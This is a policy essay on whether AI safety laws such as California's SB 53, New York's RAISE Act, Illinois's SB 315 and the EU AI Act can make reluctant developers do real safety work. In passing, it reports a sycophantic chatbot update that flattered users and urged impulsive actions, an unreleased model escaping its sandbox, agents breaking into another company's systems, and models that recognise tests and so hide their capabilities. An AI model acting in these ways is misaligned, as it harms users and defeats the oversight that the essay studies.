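# Can Regulation Produce Safe AI from Reluctant Developers?

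## What separates safe AI from AI that merely complies?

AI safety regulation requires companies to look for serious risks in their AI systems and to limit the risks they find. Much of the debate about it concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines the category differently. A committed developer would do substantial safety work without any law, while a reluctant one would do less than the law requires if it had the choice. Fines and inspections can probably make a reluctant developer do some safety work, but it is much less clear that they can make it do the work well, because much of that work involves looking for problems nobody has described yet.

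When a chatbot update passes every required test but a few experienced testers think something about the model is off and can't say what, a company can release the update or hold it back until it understands their concern. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. OpenAI released the update, saw within days that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and withdrew it.

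OpenAI chose to run these checks without a legal requirement, and a company that has experts spend significant time with each model before launch is doing more than the bare minimum. Still, the useful warning came from the part of the process that nobody could have put on a checklist beforehand. A regulator could have verified the evaluation scores, which makes them measured safety work, but could not easily have judged whether the testers were good or whether anyone with authority listened to them. OpenAI concluded afterwards that it should have given this unmeasured safety work more weight.

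Safety is an outcome, namely a low probability that a system causes severe harm. Compliance is something a company can show a regulator, such as a document, a completed process or a test result. A company can achieve either without the other. For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 34 American chemical and electroplating companies about environmental law. One electroplater complained of a $10,000 fine for testing new pollution equipment late, when another firm had dumped its waste and paid $1,000. Lawmakers sometimes create this gap between compliance and safety deliberately, because outcomes are hard to inspect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, a developer whose "high-risk" system meets the official technical standards, once these exist, is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

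Safety outcomes are unusually hard to observe in AI. Severe harms are rare, so a few years without one reveal little about how likely they are. Tests are an imperfect substitute for observing outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

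Developers can use two kinds of document to connect their procedures to safety. A safety framework describes how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks across its models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly by choice. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is more closely tied to safety because critics can challenge each step of the argument, though a company can still write a bad one.

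### Three sources of reluctance

A company may be reluctant because its leaders are indifferent to harm that falls on other people. One of the electroplating respondents said that owners spent money on the environment to keep the regulators away. Other leaders would mind the harm but are reluctant because they don't expect it. Another electroplater recalled dumping everything fifteen years earlier because "we didn't know any better", and thought it ludicrous to disagree once someone had presented the danger. Disbelief about severe AI risk is harder to overcome by presenting the danger because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, the evidence is slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

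The third source is competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders argued in November 2026 that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that a pause in training had come "at a real competitive cost".

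The source of a company's reluctance affects what a law must do to make it act. Let *v* be the value that a company's leaders place on some piece of safety work, *c* its direct cost, and *d* the business they would lose to rivals who skip it. Without a law, the company does the work only if *v* > *c* + *d*. An indifferent company has a *v* near zero. A disbelieving company also has a low *v*, because it would mind the harm but thinks it very unlikely. A company held back by competition has a *v* between *c* and *c* + *d*, so it wants to do the work but would lose too much business by doing it alone. If a law binds every rival, *d* shrinks towards zero and this company does the work for its own reasons. The other two still have *v* < *c*. They will do the work only if *v* + *qp* > *c*, where *p* is the penalty for skipping it and *q* is the chance of getting caught.

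All of this depends on rivals obeying too. In a companion survey of 233 firms, Gunningham and colleagues found that news of penalties against other companies partly served to reassure firms that had paid for compliance that competitors who cheated would probably not get away with it. One manager said that without enforcement, before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing". The same problem arises between countries. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruling out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

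A law also removes the competitive loss only for work that a regulator can check. If rivals can quietly skimp on the rest, a company that takes it seriously still bears the loss *d*. So even under a well-enforced law, a willing company may be able to run the required tests without falling behind, but still face nearly as much pressure as before to ignore its testers' unease.

### Are AI companies just companies?

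An outsider can't easily tell a company that skips safety work because of competition from one that doesn't care about safety, and the second has an incentive to pose as the first. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, pointed to technology companies' long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

Some critics go further and argue that the distinction hardly matters, because everyone should treat AI labs as ordinary profit-maximisers. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology corporations and investors can pay for, and they expect a return. The critics argue that any lab letting safety seriously damage its profits would lose its funding to a lab that didn't, whatever its founders believed. On this view, unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety frameworks last until they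 become expensive, and the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in 2023 showed who held power there. The critics accept that profit and safety can align, and they expect labs to go on doing useful technical safety research because reliable products sell. They expect conflict when outsiders try to constrain the company.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a reasonable but imperfect test of this. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. We would not expect that from a company simply racing at all costs. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a profit-maximising company worried about its reputation and lawsuits might well have paused too. The critics'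 view seems the safest planning assumption, because a law that works only on companies with good intentions is fragile. It is probably too strong as a description of every lab, since if it were wholly true, the committed developer would be an imaginary standard that no actual company met.

Studies of other industries suggest that money may not be the only reason people comply with rules. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) distinguished three kinds of motive: calculated (costs and penalties), normative (a sense of duty), and social (the good opinion of others). Among Danish farmers subject to environmental rules, normative and social motives influenced compliance as much as calculated ones did, and coercion by inspectors could backfire. *Compliance Motivations* (May, 2004), which covered American homebuilders, similarly distinguished a sense of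 obligation from the fear of getting caught.

Motives also vary by type of firm. In interviews by Gunningham and colleagues, 90 per cent of the electroplaters, mostly small businesses, called the threat of fines and prison a powerful motivator for their industry, yet about 40 per cent also spoke of doing the right thing. Most of the large chemical companies thought fines had little effect on them. They worried about publicity and whether the neighbours would keep tolerating the plant. Frontier developers are large and heavily watched, so the chemical companies seem the closer parallel, though managers may flatter themselves when they explain their motives.

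A duty to obey the law differs from a wish to prevent harm. A company whose leaders think AI catastrophe is science fiction may still do everything the regulations require, honestly and on time. But its sense of duty gives it no reason to look for risks the regulations leave out.

### Forms of regulation

How much the gap between compliance and safety matters depends on the form of the law. A prescriptive rule fixes the method, for example by requiring a certain kind of data or banning a certain kind of tool. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that such rules suit AI badly because the technology varies too much and changes too fast for a regulator to know the right method in advance. It points out that a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes even if developers are banned from using race as a variable.

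A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. This works where a regulator can state the result and test for it. Coglianese and Crum see no difficulty in applying the ordinary braking test to an AI-assisted car brake. No comparable test exists for a general-purpose model because it has so many uses.

Management-based regulation requires a company to study and manage its own risks, but does not fix the method or the result. Some proponents compare it to a dog's leash, which lets the animal roam but protects passers-by only while someone keeps a firm grip on it. This is a difficulty with reluctant developers, because the person holding the leash works for the company.

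Disclosure rules require a company to report or publish what it has done and found, and leave customers, investors, journalists and officials to react. Under licensing, a company may not train or release a system without the state's permission. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) treats registration and disclosure as one of three supports that AI rules need, alongside monitoring and enforcement. It also cites an earlier proposal for licences to develop or deploy frontier systems.

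Liability makes a company pay when its product hurts someone, so it should give even an indifferent company a reason to look for failures that no rule mentions. It is weakest against the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes exchanging part of this liability for voluntary certification. Private bodies licensed by a government commission would certify developers, who would then no longer owe compensation when other people misused their models. The exchange is worthwhile only to the extent that certification reliably identifies safe developers.

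Any of these forms can be general or specific. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats this as a separate choice. It considers how specific the requirement should be, and who should specify it, for nine safety practices, from model evaluations to protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model).

### Hollow compliance

Minimal compliance means doing exactly what a rule requires and no more. If a law required every frontier developer to test new models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon, a company could comply minimally by running the required test once and filing the score. This is not dishonest, and it may be enough if the test is good.

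Symbolic compliance is the adoption of visible signs, such as policies, offices and reports, with little change in practice. For example, a company appoints a head of biosecurity, but nobody consults this person before a release. Ritualism is following a required procedure after losing sight of its purpose. Conscientious staff might run the same test every year, long after the models have learned to recognise it. Safety-washing is presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or none, and it can happen without any law to comply with. A company might announce a new filter as a biosecurity advance when it blocks only questions whose answers are in any library. An inspector who read only the company's files could have trouble telling any of these from real safety work.

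### Three comparisons

Whether regulation "works" on a reluctant developer depends on whether you compare its results with its own before the law or with those of a committed developer. In an invented example, every new model has ten serious faults. Without a law, the committed developer finds eight of them and the reluctant developer finds two. After a law comes into force, the reluctant developer finds five.

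Five is a poor result compared with the eight that the committed developer found voluntarily, so anyone who calls compelled safety work second-rate is right. But it is a large improvement on the two that the reluctant developer would otherwise have found. Evidence that compelled work is worse than voluntary work is therefore not evidence against that improvement.

The same law could also change how many faults the committed developer finds. The developer might now find nine, because its rivals can no longer undercut it by skipping the work, or six, because its best people spend their days writing reports for the regulator. The large chemical companies that Gunningham and colleagues interviewed treated compliance as a baseline and commonly went well beyond it, so a decline is not inevitable.

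But suppose the number of faults the committed developer finds does fall from eight to six, while the reluctant developer's rises from two to five. Together they now find eleven faults instead of ten, but the total may not be the right measure. If either company's model could cause a catastrophe, the weaker company matters most, and its improvement probably outweighs the other's decline. If the danger lies mainly in the single most capable model, and the committed developer is training it, the law has made things worse.

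## What is the least that AI laws let a developer do?

Imagine a company, Marlow, that trains some of the world's most capable AI models and sells them in the United States and Europe. Its leaders have told their lawyers to obey every AI safety law to the letter and spend nothing beyond that. Most of the rules the lawyers have to read come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sums up the three states' laws as requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

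### California: the developer writes its own standard

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Marlow is large, so all the duties apply to it. A well-funded start-up with little revenue might have only some of them. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its civil penalties only to large developers.

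The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable risk that the developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would have fallen outside this definition, even though testers were uneasy about it.

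Marlow's main duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The document has to describe how Marlow "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use
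- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these procedures
- managing the risks of using its own models internally

The list covers most of what a committed developer would think about, but it sets no thresholds, names no tests and specifies no level of risk at which Marlow must hold a model back. Marlow chooses those, and the state can then fine Marlow for not following them. Suppose a rival's framework promises outside testers four weeks with every new model, and the rival breaks the law by giving them three. Marlow's framework promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate", so Marlow complies if it considers outside testing and decides against it, even though the rival's model got three weeks of outside testing and Marlow's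 model got none.

There is presumably some lower limit on what counts as a framework. The statute defines one as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Marlow can be liable for failing to publish a compliant document, so a page that only states good intentions might not qualify. It is unclear how much more a court would expect. According to the statute's opening findings, safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no operative section requires it.

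Marlow can also lower its standard later. It must review the framework once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. If a promise becomes expensive to keep, Marlow's easiest lawful option is to amend it before departing from it and accept any embarrassment that follows.

#### Reports before release and after incidents

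Marlow must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This information takes little time to compile. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took to follow the framework. Marlow can apparently report that no outside evaluators took part, unless it has promised to use them.

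The law treats internal use separately because a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer sees it. Marlow must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that Marlow specifies. The public does not see these summaries.

Marlow has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied Marlow's best model and nobody got hurt, Marlow would probably not have to file an incident report with California. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come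 about also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Marlow may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

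#### Employees, lawsuits and the size of the fine

Marlow's own staff are most likely to notice if it doesn't follow its framework. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. California's general employment law also protects every other employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI testing organisation METR.

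An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. For everything else only the Attorney General can, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost several times that. Even so, the amounts are small. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, and it has probably grown since. If Marlow earns $20 billion a year, the largest fine for one violation comes to

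$1,000,000 ÷ $20,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005 per cent of annual revenue.

Marlow earns the maximum fine of $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue per violation. A year's salaries for a small evaluation team would exceed $1 million, so if the fine were the only consequence, Marlow would often do better to break its promises than to keep them. Its lawyers would probably still advise keeping them, because a public lawsuit from the Attorney General could drive away customers and staff, which could hurt Marlow far more than the fine.

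### What California gave up

Marlow would have faced a stricter law if Newsom had signed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties, and could not have released a model while such a risk remained. From 2026, the developer would have needed a yearly independent audit.

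The "reasonable care" standard would have been a serious problem for Marlow, because Marlow could not have defined it. After a disaster, a court would have compared Marlow's conduct with what a careful developer would have done, and a framework full of "where appropriate" would have been poor evidence of care. The penalties were also different in kind. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The bill covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, so even the cheapest would have carried a maximum penalty of about $10 million for a first violation.

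Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 nevertheless kept a threshold based on computing power, but crossing it triggers far fewer obligations. SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also noted that newer state bills had dropped SB 1047's provisions on developer liability. The requirements that remained were mostly things leading companies already did. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry best practice, and the only shortcoming listed is that not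 all of them reported consistently enough.

The critics of SB 1047 were right that nobody in 2024 could have told a developer with much confidence what reasonable care in training a frontier model required. A published framework at least gives the state something definite to enforce. Replacing the reasonable care standard with such a framework may be good for a committed developer, which gets certainty and would have done the work anyway. But it also removes the only obligation that Marlow couldn't have drafted for itself.

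### New York: a similar law with a regulator

New York softened its rules in the same way, but within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the bill's safeguards provided recourse against careless companies, which California's law lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with a new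 one, much of it identical to SB 53.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Marlow can reuse most of its California paperwork. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, so the vaguest promises are less likely to comply. Marlow must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred; California allows 15 days. Marlow also needs a state office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on an unusual schedule. New York's article has no section protecting whistleblowers.

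The most important difference is New York's office, which sits within the Department of Financial Services and can adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update SB 53's definitions. New York's office might therefore define "in detail" in a year or two, which would raise Marlow's minimum without a new statute. The office probably can't also set a level of acceptable risk, because the powers listed in the law concern information.

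To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, Marlow, like any large frontier developer, must also register by filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Registration resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the statute has no step at which an official judges whether Marlow is safe enough. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For more serious breaches, including breaking its own framework, the Attorney General can sue Marlow for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

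The state was still assembling its enforcement staff in late 2026. The new office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Governor Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton that will help the office review companies' frameworks. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A few good reviewers could make a real difference to Marlow, because customers and journalists would no longer be the only people reading its framework.

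### Illinois: an auditor, from 2028

Illinois went further than the other two states when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly independent audit as the main difference. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when Marlow must file a disclosure statement much like New York's. The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had delayed both duties from 2027 to 2028 in amendments that responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others.

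The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate sent forward, has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. Marlow and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and Marlow may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and Marlow must let it see all reasonably necessary materials without redactions. The auditor's report must assess Marlow's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. Marlow then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

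This makes symbolic compliance harder. A competent auditor could discover in a few interviews that nobody consults the head of biosecurity. But the auditor assesses whether Marlow has substantially complied with the Act's framework section, which, like California's, lets Marlow decide what to promise in its framework. Fortune (2026) described the job as reviewing whether developers comply with their own policies. The auditor may recommend better procedures for complying, but the Act doesn't require it to judge whether Marlow's thresholds are sensible or its models are safe, so a developer with low standards and good records would probably pass.

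The fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. Skipping the audit is a violation, but a year's audit of a frontier developer may cost more than the first fine for skipping it.

All three states also let a developer comply with a federal standard instead, if a state agency decides that it is equivalent or stricter. No such federal law exists yet. According to Morrison Foerster, this option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but extends to frameworks and audits in Illinois. A federal law would probably not change much for Marlow. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the frontier provisions of a draft federal bill closely track the three state laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,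 describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

### The European Union: duties about the risk itself

The EU AI Act gives Marlow less freedom. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure. An American state can fine Marlow for breaking a promise about a risk, but the Commission can also decide that the promise was inadequate.

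The Act's wording is very general, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice describing how a company can comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, according to official guidelines cited by Kodama and Chen.

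Marlow's lawyers would probably recommend signing, since inventing and defending an alternative looks like more work. But the safety chapter is much more specific than the state laws. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, signatories must assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition does not include harmful manipulation. Signatories' evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, with a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. Qualified outside evaluators must also test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

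The contrast is clearest in security. In California, Marlow must describe its practices for protecting model weights and then follow them, however weak they are. Under the Code, it still writes its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code also requires Marlow to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Marlow must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten, and other serious harms within 15.

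Marlow still has plenty of room for minimal compliance. Much of the Code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and Marlow will interpret each of them as loosely as it thinks the Commission will tolerate. It can also argue that its next model is similarly safe to the last one and skip the outside evaluators. The Code requires companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to give risk managers incentives to estimate risk correctly, but a company can set up channels for these challenges and still have a culture in which nobody uses them.

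How much of this Marlow gets away with depends on the Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Marlow has $20 billion of revenue, so its maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation in California, and losing the European market would be worse. In principle, an indifferent company has good reason to take the EU's duties seriously, provided it believes the Commission can recognise inadequate work.

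### China, Australia and a voluntary commitment

China's rules focus on controlling content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep forbidden content out of their outputs, including anything that threatens state power or national unity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and can fine it under other laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The assessment and filing come before launch, which makes them more intrusive than anything in California, but the Measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses only internally.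 A developer could satisfy the Measures with a model that refuses political questions and has had no serious testing for loss of control.

Chip Dispatch reported in November 2026 that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier developers. Marlow doesn't have to do anything to comply until those rules become law.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of October 2026 is voluntary, so Marlow can lawfully ignore it. If Marlow signs for the sake of appearances, any promises it copies into its California framework become binding. The Commitment itself carries no fine, but Marlow may break SB 53 if it misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A lawyer who wanted only to minimise Marlow's exposure would advise it not to sign and to say little publicly.

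### The cheapest lawful response to each regime

| Regime | Cheapest lawful response | Who checks it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a loosely worded framework, keep to it or amend it, and file the required reports | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries; only the Attorney General can sue for penalties | $1 million per violation |
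| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Add detail to the California framework, register, and report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Register, reuse the framework, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it | An independent auditor whom the developer hires; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
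| EU AI Act | Sign the Code's safety chapter and read "adequate" as narrowly as the Commission will accept | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; also withdrawal from the market |
| China, Interim Measures | Filter forbidden content, pass the security assessment and file the algorithm | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other statutes |
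| Australia, planned rules | Wait for the legislation | A planned regulator | None yet |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Don't sign | No authority with legal power to enforce it | None |

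## Did developers promise more or less once the law could hold them to it?

In the documents they wrote for SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to examine more kinds of risk than their voluntary policies cover, but they mostly promised to do less about the risks they find. Anthropic provides the closest thing to a direct comparison because it keeps two documents about catastrophic risk from the same models. California can fine Anthropic for breaking its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, dates from 2023, and the company describes it as voluntary. A misleading statement about the RSP might still break the law, but departing from the RSP would not. Since the same company wrote both documents, differences in wealth or skill between companies can't explain why they differ.

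### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. By July 2026 Anthropic had also listed harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

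The voluntary policy covers fewer risks. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, and the automation of research in fields such as AI. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks in version 3.0, in February 2026, without explaining why. Anthropic also removed its references to cyber operations, though earlier versions had only listed these as under assessment.

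The binding document probably covers more risks because of the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and it sets a much lower threshold of harm than the RSP. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack by an AI model that killed a hundred people could meet California's definition but would probably not meet the RSP's.

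Anthropic is more specific in the RSP about its thresholds and what it will do when they are crossed. It will treat the AI research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, it will keep its ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that catch dangerous conversations, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and bounties for finding ways around them. Users might well notice if Anthropic removed the filters.

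Anthropic's compliance framework sorts models into tiers for each risk and explains the company's approach to mitigations. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has criticized the framework. Writing there in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says the binding document is "significantly thinner" than the RSP and attaches no binding mitigations to its tiers. If so, a model could reach the top tier without the framework requiring Anthropic to take any particular step, including stopping. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

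Anthropic says it keeps two documents because they serve different purposes. The compliance framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP sets out what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The company also wants to keep the RSP focused on a few central measures instead of expanding it to meet every legal obligation. This explanation is plausible, since a law that treats 50 deaths as catastrophic calls for a different document than a policy about existential threats does.

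A developer acting in good faith also has a reason to keep its binding document thin. Suppose Anthropic wants to promise two months of testing for every new model. It would get about the same public credit for the promise in either document, but if the promise were in the compliance framework, California's Attorney General could sue Anthropic for breaking it. Any company therefore has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, however much it cares about safety. So the thin binding document is weak evidence that Anthropic is reluctant, but better evidence of what a reluctant developer would publish, because that developer wouldn't write a voluntary document at all.

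Some commitments have moved the other way. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared individual commitments across successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP no longer contained its promises about security audits, which had moved to a compliance document. It is hard to tell whether that document has become stronger overall. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changes against the text.

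### Dropping the pause

In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. If Gallagher is right about the compliance framework, this promise was the largest difference between the framework and the RSP when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

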